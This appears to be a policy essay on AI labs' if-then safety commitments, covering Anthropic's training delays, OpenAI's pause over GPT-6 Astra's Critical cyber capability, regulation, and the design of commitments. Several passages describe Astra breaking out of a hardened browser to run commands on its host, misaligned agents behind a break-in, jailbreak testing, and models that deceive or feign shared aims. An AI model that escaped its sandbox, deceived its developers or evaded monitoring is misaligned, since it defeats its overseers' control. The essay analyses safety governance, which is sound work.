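Each of OpenAI's pauses followed an incident. Anthropic postponed its next pretraining run from November 2026 to January 2027 without an incident or an existing rule forcing it to. The company had declared on 10 November that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated research. At that threshold, its new policy requires it to pursue the goals in its roadmap but does not mention postponing a training run.

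Amodei described other delays in his essay of 30 November. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes him as saying that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, which were not yet good enough for more capable models. It had also limited one model's use inside the company while it strengthened monitoring. He called these delays "costly".

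The release pause tests deployment lag more directly than the postponed training run does, because a launch had to wait for a particular safeguard. Nine months after dropping its promise to pause, Anthropic still held back models whose classifiers weren't ready. Its remaining commitment to maintain ASL-3 protections may have contributed, but Amodei attributes the decision to the company's own judgement of the classifiers.

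Postponing the run may have caused little real delay. One reader of StanislavKrym's post suggested that Anthropic might have just finished pretraining one generation of models and would have spent the time on post-training anyway. Another replied that Amodei had made the claim so publicly that an employee would probably expose it if it were false. Public statements can't settle this, but evaluators with access to the training schedule could. The outcome was also still unknown in early December, because Amodei had said he would extend the delay if security and alignment weren't good enough by January.

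### Why the companies could afford to wait

The delays were short compared with the gaps between companies. Amodei wrote that American developers are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, and the gaps between the American companies are smaller. A developer with a three-month lead would lose half of it in a six-week delay. The net loss should be smaller for Anthropic because its smaller-scale research continued. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Amodei expected this research to recover some of the delay, "but far from all" of it.

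Anthropic also kept selling its existing models, including two it had released on 9 November, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2. Postponing a pretraining run reduces revenue only later, by delaying the resulting model's release. Withdrawing a popular product for six weeks would be much harder for a company, because customers would have to move to a rival immediately.

Anthropic's closest rival, OpenAI, had also slowed down. OpenAI's pauses in August and September totaled about three and a half weeks, although they covered different kinds of work and may not have delayed its products by that long. But Google kept updating its models throughout the year, so Anthropic couldn't count on everyone waiting.

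The events of the summer probably changed how managers judged the risk. In the September essay, Amodei argued that every frontier company should act as if the break-in at Hugging Face had happened to it. He warned that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable but equally misaligned group of AI agents might be able to take over the internet. For anyone who believed that, *r* in the formula had become very large, and losing six weeks was minor by comparison.

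Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day of the announcement, ABC News reports. One day's price can't show what caused the rise, and the shares had been volatile. The company's value fell from $2 trillion on its first day of trading to about $1.3 trillion by the end of November, according to Scripps News. Still, the rise doesn't support the idea that markets force a company to train without interruption.

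A voluntary delay may also have served Anthropic's interests. Amodei was asking for legislation that would slow Anthropic's rivals too, and his proposal was more persuasive once his own company had already delayed. Johnson reads the delay partly as an attempt to get other frontier companies to call for a larger halt. If that worked, Anthropic would lose six weeks but avoid a much longer disadvantage.

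These delays show that competition leaves developers more freedom than the simple argument implies. But neither company was keeping a promise to pause for a fixed time, so the delays don't show that advance commitments create that freedom. They also lasted only weeks, and the same leaders might decide differently if a safeguard needed a year. Amodei still calls a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

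### What the law adds

Both companies now ask for rules that also bind their competitors. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on the same day as Amodei's essay, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, proposed shared safety standards. They wanted to avoid putting "those who exercise greater caution at a competitive disadvantage", as quoted in Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’*. Under their proposal, developers would have to show that they have sufficient safeguards before passing each successive capability threshold.

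Existing rules do less than this. They differ in whether they require a safeguard or only a published policy, and in what happens to a company that doesn't comply.

| Rule | What it requires | Does it require safeguards? | Legal penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | A published framework, which the developer must follow | Only those the developer has chosen | Up to $1 million per violation |
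| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | A published framework, on a similar model | Only those the developer has chosen | Yes |
| EU code of practice | A safety framework, risk assessments and measures that keep risks acceptable | Yes, but the developer chooses the method | Fines under the AI Act |
| White House accord | Internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee | No particular safeguard | None |

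Under SB 53, a developer can change its framework, but it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days of a material change. The law therefore makes it riskier to break a promise secretly but leaves it fairly easy to revise one openly. A fine of $1 million is small for a company that has just raised $81 billion, although a public finding that it broke the law might hurt more.

The payoff table suggests that a law like this will encourage developers to promise less, because it punishes them for breaking promises but not for making modest ones. Anthropic has written a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to meet its legal obligations, and thezvi thinks the company treats its other document, the Responsible Scaling Policy, as the real one. If so, the document a court could enforce may not be the one with the more ambitious goals. New York's legislators first passed a stricter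 version of their law that prohibited releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final version follows California's approach.

The European rules come closest to requiring a safeguard. The AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, and following the code of practice is one way to show compliance. A company can decline to sign the code, but it can't opt out of the Act if it offers its models in the EU. Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover. But the Act doesn't require developers to deploy a particular classifier by a particular date, and a good method can go unused if a developer reduces the risk in another way.

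President Trump and six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, signed the White House accord on 29 September 2026. The accord has no legal force, and the Associated Press described it as an agreement to "self-police". Its most useful part may be the outside auditors, since conditional promises work only if each company knows what the others are doing. Amodei writes that the accord recommends steps similar to the embedded evaluators Anthropic had already promised.

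Amodei's own proposals would change the payoffs more directly. One would limit the computing power that companies can use for AI research and development. The other would block companies from training or deploying models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security. Johnson reports that Amodei prefers the second, because a developer could then move faster by building safer technology. Any company that finished its safeguards late would lose time.

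Anthropic's new waiting period gives a rough idea of how much difference such a law could make. The company will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it in research to improve the capabilities of later models. Amodei recommends that legislation require more than 60 days. Anthropic calls the period an experiment and may lengthen it, but for now it will wait alone for less than a quarter of the time it would accept if its rivals had to wait too.

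## Delays caused by the commitment itself

An if-then commitment adds some delays of its own. Before the company has to act, someone must establish that a model has met the trigger, which can take months of testing. The commitment may then require a safeguard that the company chose years earlier, before anyone knew whether it would work or could be built.

### When tests stop giving a clear answer

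Anthropic's recent models pass most of the biology tests that its staff can run quickly, so the company can no longer argue convincingly that the models pose little risk. But passing doesn't establish that a model would help someone make a weapon, which also takes laboratory skill and materials. Anthropic calls this a "zone of ambiguity".

To narrow the gap, Anthropic supported a large wet-lab trial, in which people do real laboratory work instead of answering questions. The results remained ambiguous, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they end. The company could still act on a finding that the old model clearly helped people, because a more capable successor probably would too. But if the old model made little difference, the company would learn little about the new one.

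Developers can write harder tests, but models soon catch up. In *Challenges in Creating "If-Then Commitments" for Extreme Security*, Painter (2025), METR's policy director, described research tasks that METR had designed to take an expert eight hours. Language models did about as well on them as people did in their first two hours. Painter expected developers to find it increasingly hard to show that a model lacked a dangerous ability. He suggested basing some triggers on how people use a model, or on reports of incidents. These are easier to observe than a hidden ability, but they appear only once people are using the model, which leaves little or no time to prepare.

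Requiring frequent tests can also keep teams from improving them. Anthropic's first policy required a full assessment every three months. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), this forced teams to prioritize frequent testing over making the tests more thorough. In October 2024 the company extended the interval to six months, or sooner if a model's effective computing power had grown fourfold.

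### The decision to activate ASL-3

The same revision changed what happened when the evidence was unclear. Staff had previously relied on tests specified in advance, but now they had to make a positive case that a model was well short of a threshold. In May 2025 they could no longer make a good enough case for Claude Opus 4, so Anthropic activated the ASL-3 safeguards. It announced the step on 22 May (Crouse, 2025, *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules*) and called it "precautionary and provisional".

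More than nine months later, Karnofsky wrote that Anthropic still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. If the policy had required proof of danger, Anthropic would still not have deployed the safeguards in February 2026. He now thinks it was a mistake to imagine a single threshold that a model would visibly cross.

Anthropic could act on weak evidence partly because the safeguards were affordable. Suppose an unprotected model would do harm *H* if it is dangerous, the safeguard costs *C*, and the model is dangerous with probability *p*. If the safeguard would prevent all of the harm, it is worth using when *p* × *H* is more than *C*, or

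*p* > *C* / *H*

If *H* is 100 and the safeguard costs 2, a 2 per cent chance of danger is enough to justify using it. If the trigger instead requires the company to stop development at a cost of 40, managers need to believe the chance is above 40 per cent, even if the model and the evidence are the same. Precaution also costs less when the company can reverse it, and Anthropic reserved the right to turn the safeguards off if it later found that a model didn't need them.

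Acting early made Anthropic's position harder for outsiders to follow. In a discussion of *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, a critical post on the Effective Altruism Forum, one reader was unsure how a model that had reached ASL-3 differed from one that the company was treating as if it had.

Anthropic also narrowed the security half of the standard on 14 May, eight days before the announcement. The policy had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state, but the new version excluded all sophisticated insiders and anyone a state had compromised. The company argued that the biological threat came from many people using an unguarded model, which a jailbreak was more likely to cause than theft. The argument is reasonable, but the timing suggests that the company was also running out of time. Karnofsky recalls that some people at Anthropic had thought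 the standard required protection against even skilled employees with authorized access to the weights, a goal he considers unrealistic for the time available.

### Pressure on the people who judge

For the thresholds above ASL-3, the old policy implied that Anthropic might have to stop developing and deploying models. Karnofsky writes that this created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities". There was similar pressure to conclude that safeguards were on track to be strong enough. He doesn't think the company made any unreasonable decisions as a result, but he felt the pressure himself.

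This testimony supports Karnofsky's decision to remove the implied pause. It also matches what the inequality above predicts, because people demand more evidence before accepting an unwelcome finding when accepting it would have worse consequences. This pressure can cause a delay that is difficult to detect, since outsiders cannot tell whether a company spent four months hesitating or running inconclusive tests.

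Under its present policy, Anthropic deals with the problem mainly by attaching smaller consequences to the finding. Every three to six months, it publishes a Risk Report that describes the level of risk, without having to show that it has met a fixed standard. Karnofsky expects this to make honesty easier, but it also means that an honest report of high risk may not stop anything.

An outside judge would relieve the pressure while keeping the consequence. Anthropic's policy requires an external review when a report covers models past the threshold for automated research and leaves out information that a safety researcher would need. Anthropic asks reviewers to comment publicly within 30 days, but its chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer still make the decision. If a review had to finish before a safeguard took effect, it would add a month to the delay.

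Anthropic revised its threshold for automated research in April 2026 and again in July, when it acknowledged that the threshold had "proven difficult to operationalize". The July revision clarified that a steady overall rate of progress wouldn't count as a doubling, even if progress would have slowed sharply without AI.

### How the Astra trigger worked

GPT-6 Astra is a case of a trigger taking effect for which there is a dated record. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the Critical level for cybersecurity if it can, without human help, find unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems and write working attacks on them. It also reaches that level if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal.

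Internal tests over a few days in early August 2026 showed a large advance. On 7 August, OpenAI wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it had concluded the night before that it could not rule out the Critical level. It paused any internal work on Astra that didn't yet meet its stricter security requirements.

OpenAI took until 1 September to confirm the level. Astra scored perfectly on ExploitBench, a test of writing attacks on known flaws, but it might have seen some of the material in training. OpenAI therefore built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws, and in that test Astra used two flaws that nobody had reported. In expert-led assessments, it also broke out of a hardened browser and ran commands on the computer running it. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) concluded that Astra met the threshold, making it the first model the company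 had placed at this level.

OpenAI started the security work when it couldn't rule out the danger, 25 days before the confirmation. It began a limited release on 3 September, two days after the designation. If it had waited for proof, it would have had to choose between releasing later and releasing with weaker protection.

Some of the safeguards were years in the making, while engineers put others together that summer.

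| Area | In place before Astra | Added or extended for Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse by customers | Refusal training, classifiers and later detection of abuse, strengthened with each launch since February; activation probes since GPT-5.6 | More robust refusals, stricter limits for high-risk accounts, checks across several conversations |
| Unauthorized actions by the model | Monitoring of internal coding agents and some training runs | Monitoring whenever Astra uses tools, including automatic stops in the released product |
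| Research environment | Ordinary isolation and access controls | Stronger isolation, tighter network limits, more protection for the weights |
| Alignment | Several long-running research projects | New tests based on the Hugging Face incident |

The safeguards against misuse had the longest lead time. OpenAI had earlier planned "as though each new model could reach" the High level, one below Critical, and February's model was the first it treated as High. By September, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests in a set of cybersecurity jailbreaks, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

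The research environment was much less ready. Paganini (2026), in *OpenAI Pauses Astra Model Over Critical Cybersecurity Risk Concerns*, described the new measures as controls that OpenAI "had not previously needed to apply". These controls caused most of the visible delay because Astra workloads had to wait to move to the new environments. OpenAI gave priority to safety and alignment work. It restarted its large reinforcement learning run on 28 August but was still holding back some smaller experiments on 1 September.

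The framework was not the only cause of this work or of the delay. OpenAI had started to rebuild its research environment after the break-in at Hugging Face in July, before it knew that Astra might be Critical. That probably explains how it could announce monitoring of all Astra's work as an agent within a day of reaching its conclusion. Without the incident, OpenAI would have had less of the system built when the same trigger was met.

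The trigger may have delayed the first release, by at most 27 days (7 August to 3 September). OpenAI hasn't said when it would otherwise have released the model. Wider access to the model's most advanced cybersecurity abilities took longer, because only a small group of testers had it at first. This longer delay had a commercial cost, since Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI regards sales to companies defending against cyberattacks as a critical source of revenue.

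Launching quickly also inconvenienced customers. OpenAI expected the safeguards to disrupt work more at launch than it intended them to in the long run. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), the safeguards could interrupt long tasks and work unrelated to cybersecurity. Users of ChatGPT or Codex might have to review an action before continuing, while a task running through the API would stop. A few more months of preparation would have given engineers time to reduce these false alarms before launch.

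### A safeguard that nobody can yet build

OpenAI's security requirements were demanding, but its engineers could meet them within weeks. Some commitments name a standard that no company can meet. RAND, a research organization, has defined five levels of security for model weights. Painter describes the third as strong enough to deter hacking groups that don't work for a state. The fifth, SL5, requires defending against top state attackers, which RAND considers impossible at present.

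Anthropic's old policy didn't name SL5, but staff expected ASL-4 to require protection against state-backed attackers, which raised the same problem. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that its models would pass the relevant thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to meet the requirement by then without pausing development, perhaps for years, or restricting models to very limited settings. Starting early doesn't solve this, because the company can't schedule what is missing. When its models pass the thresholds, the company has to stop for an unknown period or change its commitment.

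A less demanding standard can be just as hard for a small company to meet. Painter recalled hearing that a developer with 30 employees might have to stop its research and assign everyone to security.

Anthropic also considered a third option, defining the higher levels so that it could easily comply, but rejected it as contrary to the spirit of the policy. Instead, it moved protection against states into its recommendations for the whole industry and took on smaller research projects on extreme security.

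Those projects suggest some caution in calling a safeguard unreachable. In May 2026, Anthropic doubted that isolated networks were a practical option within the next one to two years. By October it had built prototype environments to measure how much isolation would slow its work, and it planned to run some inference systems in isolation soon. This is far short of SL5, but after five months of work Anthropic was planning to do part of what it had doubted was practical.

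### Limits on outgoing data

A company can also meet a requirement with a measure that takes too much of its attention. For ASL-3, Anthropic put a great deal of work into egress bandwidth controls, which limit how fast data can leave the systems that hold model weights.

These controls work because the weights are so large. Suppose the weights fill 2 terabytes and the limit is 20 gigabytes a day. A thief who has already broken in would need 100 days to copy them, which gives the company more time to notice. Anthropic reported that setting the limits also improved its ability to detect and respond to attacks, because staff had to find out how data was leaving its internal systems.

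The same limit does not protect small secrets, because an attacker could send out a 20-megabyte file describing a new training method in about a minute and a half. It also does not stop an attacker from tampering with a model instead of copying it.

Karnofsky considers the controls a fairly good bet, though he accepts that others may disagree. But he suspects that the focus on weights, which included these controls, drew effort away from ordinary security, the many small improvements that help against most attacks. Anthropic's later choices are consistent with that suspicion. In May 2026 it delayed the first phase of its extreme security project by four and a half months so that the same people could work on a list of ordinary improvements. It aims to complete a strong majority of that list by July 2027.

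By 2025 the policy described the kinds of attacker that security had to stop, and Anthropic selected the measures, so the policy didn't force this choice of method. Even a commitment that doesn't name a method can therefore concentrate effort too narrowly, because staff tend to choose a few large projects that they can point to as proof of compliance.

### Promising a method, an outcome or capacity

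A developer preparing for a future safeguard can commit to a method, such as a particular classifier, or to an outcome, such as how hard the model must be to jailbreak. It can also commit capacity, meaning a budget, staff or a reserved place in a training run, and decide later how to use it.

| Promise | Example | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named method | Anthropic's goal of checking a sample of its training data against the principles it sets for Claude | Work can start immediately, and others can see whether it happened | The method may turn out to add nothing |
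| Outcome | Anthropic's goal of finding jailbreaks at least as well as its paid outside testers do | Staff can switch to a better method | Someone has to measure the result, and it may be unreachable |
| Capacity | OpenAI's 2023 pledge of computing power for alignment research | Useful whichever method succeeds | Managers can divert the resources, or the work may produce nothing |

Anthropic's changelog records several methods that became outdated. For example, the company's first policy specified the amount of computing power that staff should use to draw out a model's abilities during tests. Anthropic later replaced this with a general requirement to match the effort of a realistic attacker. It now considers any fixed list of safeguards for future capability levels "overly rigid".

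The choice depends on how likely the named method is to remain the best one. In an invented example, preparing for a named method saves 4 months if the company still wants that method when the trigger arrives. If a better method has appeared, the preparation is wasted and changing the commitment takes another 2 months. With probability *q* that a better method appears, the average saving in months is

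4(1 − *q*) − 2*q* = 4 − 6*q*

Preparing capacity that suits any method saves 2 months in every case.

| Chance that a better method replaces the named one | Average saving from naming a method | Saving from general capacity |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.4 | 2 |
| 33% | 2 | 2 |
| 67% | 0 | 2 |
| 100% | −2 | 2 |

Naming a method is better only if the chance that it will be replaced is below a third. That may be true of output classifiers for biological weapons, which developers have already deployed and improved. If the safeguard a company will need doesn't exist yet, any method it names today will be the wrong one, as in the last row.

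A promise of capacity is the most suitable commitment for a method that nobody has invented yet. It settles staffing and approval in advance and guarantees the method a place in the next training run, but it can't shorten the research. The company also needs a rule for deciding which methods qualify, and that rule can depend on a result. For instance, the company could reserve two weeks in every round of post-training for any safety method that has passed an agreed test on a frontier model. OpenAI's experience suggests that such a promise should state how much capacity the company will provide in each period, so that managers can't keep postponing it.

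Outsiders may reasonably prefer more detail. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored twelve frameworks on 65 criteria drawn largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18 per cent, and the highest, Anthropic's, was 34 per cent. A framework that combined the best practice on every criterion would still score only 54 per cent. The paper found that companies tend to promise to develop safeguards without specifying them, so nobody can judge in advance whether the planned response is adequate.

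Stelling and colleagues recognize that the comparison with other industries sets a high standard, because aviation and nuclear power learned which precautions work over decades of accidents. Their criticism applies more strongly to outcomes and decisions than to methods. A company may not know which classifier it will use in 2028, but it can state how much risk it will tolerate and who can stop a launch. All twelve companies scored below 25 per cent on defining the risk they would accept.

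### Achievable targets and acceptable risk

Karnofsky advises setting ambitious but achievable targets, which addresses the problem with SL5. He compares this to running a 5-kilometre race, where he would go faster aiming for a personal record than for a world record. He also wants companies to get as much safety as possible relative to the commercial burden, since a burdensome requirement that achieves little can turn employees against safety work in general.

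A target that a company can achieve may still leave too much risk. Anthropic's policy distinguishes what the company plans to do at each capability threshold from what it thinks the whole industry should do to keep the risk low. For models that could replace the rare experts needed to design new biological weapons, Anthropic plans to extend protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more uses and to advise policymakers. It recommends that the industry make even well-funded teams unlikely to jailbreak or steal a model, which would probably require RAND's fourth level of security.

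Zvi objected in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic promises to make a good argument for safety but decides for itself what counts as one. He thinks almost no meaningful commitments remain on whether to release a model. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* described the industry's frameworks as having "weak teeth" and recommended that Anthropic reverse changes it had made in the third version, though it credited the company with a comparatively detailed framework. Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic didn't lower any safeguard already in place, so the missing commitments concern future models.

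Both sides are partly right, because they want commitments for different purposes. Karnofsky's rule is a good way to get safeguards built sooner, and the ASL-3 work supports it. But following the rule doesn't show whether the safeguards are sufficient, because what engineers can achieve by a certain date has no necessary connection to how dangerous a model will be. A company that uses achievable targets to speed up its work still needs a separate standard for deciding when to stop.

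### How Anthropic has graded its goals

Anthropic has published grades for several goals in the Frontier Safety Roadmap that replaced its fixed requirements. *Previous goals* (2026) lists the original wording and target dates alongside the results.

| Goal | Target date | Anthropic's assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Report on how long to keep customers' data | 1 April 2026 | Completed on 29 March; no further public goal |
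| Choose and begin unconventional security projects | 1 April 2026 | Completed by 2 April |
| Proposals for policymakers | 1 July 2026 | Considered fulfilled as of 8 July |
| First phase of a prototype for working under extreme security | 15 May, later 30 September 2026 | "Broadly achieved", without the physical security |
| Prototype for checking which weights produced an output | 30 September 2026 | Achieved |
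| Checks that Claude follows its published principles | 1 October 2026 | Partly carried out; retired on 19 October |
| Automated search for jailbreaks | 1 January 2027 | Completed on 6 October 2026 |

The jailbreak goal is the best evidence that a nonbinding target can produce quick results. Anthropic was only moderately confident that it would meet the goal, but finished almost three months early. It compared its automated system with people who had attacked its biological weapons classifiers for rewards, using eight questions and three generations of classifiers. The system beat the best human attempt in 23 of the 24 combinations and tied in the other. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the human attackers took weeks or months. Better models probably made the goal easier to reach, so the roadmap may not be the only reason Anthropic finished early.

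The goal concerning Claude's principles shows what can go wrong when a commitment names a method. Staff checked a representative sample of training data and rewards but found nothing that existing reviews had missed. They stopped checking routinely, and a later check also found nothing. Stopping was sensible if the existing reviews are good, but the agreement between the two kinds of review is less reassuring if both overlook the same problems.

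Anthropic grades itself, and some of the early goals were only to write a report or choose a project. When it postponed the extreme security project, it said that other security work would do more good. The company has promised to try not to weaken a goal simply because it can't carry it out, but an outsider can't easily tell whether a goal changed because the company couldn't meet it or because its priorities changed.

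Fixed dates help a team plan, but they don't move up when a capability arrives early, and the roadmap's dates also turned out to be too late for one of its purposes. Anthropic (2026) thought it plausible that AI could dramatically accelerate research as soon as early 2027, and expected to have finished most of its goals by then. It declared that threshold met on 10 November 2026, but automated investigation of attacks and comprehensive monitoring of its own AI development weren't due until 1 January 2027, and the broad list of security improvements wasn't due until July. The alignment goal had been retired three weeks before that declaration without a replacement.

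### Judging today's models by yesterday's standards

Companies that repeatedly revise their commitments also risk adjusting their standards to suit the models they already have. One proposed remedy is the retroactive if-then commitment, in which developers ask what they would have promised a few years ago, before the present models existed, and carry out that promise now.

The proposal's example is a hypothetical commitment, made in 2020, to pause if AI showed deceptive or misaligned behaviour, or pretended to share its developers' aims. Models have since done these things or come close. Nobody knows which safeguards would be adequate, so under the proposal companies should pause until safety researchers agree on them and developers put them in place. An ambiguous result would be enough to trigger the pause, because the purpose is to respond when a model looks potentially dangerous.

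A retroactive commitment is appealing because people in 2020 had no current product to protect, but they also knew less. Anthropic's 2023 policy would have required stricter safeguards, called ASL-3, once a model showed certain abilities to survive and copy itself without help. A year later the company decided that the level of ability it had chosen didn't justify those safeguards. A retroactive commitment would bring back mistakes like this along with the good judgements. People would also disagree about what they would have promised, and researchers might never agree on when the pause should end.

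A promise made after its trigger has already been met would also give engineers no head start. It could settle the decision to act, but all the work of building the safeguard would remain. A more practical version would use promises that companies have actually made. Before weakening a threshold, a developer could publish what the old wording would require of its current models and explain why it no longer intends to meet those requirements.
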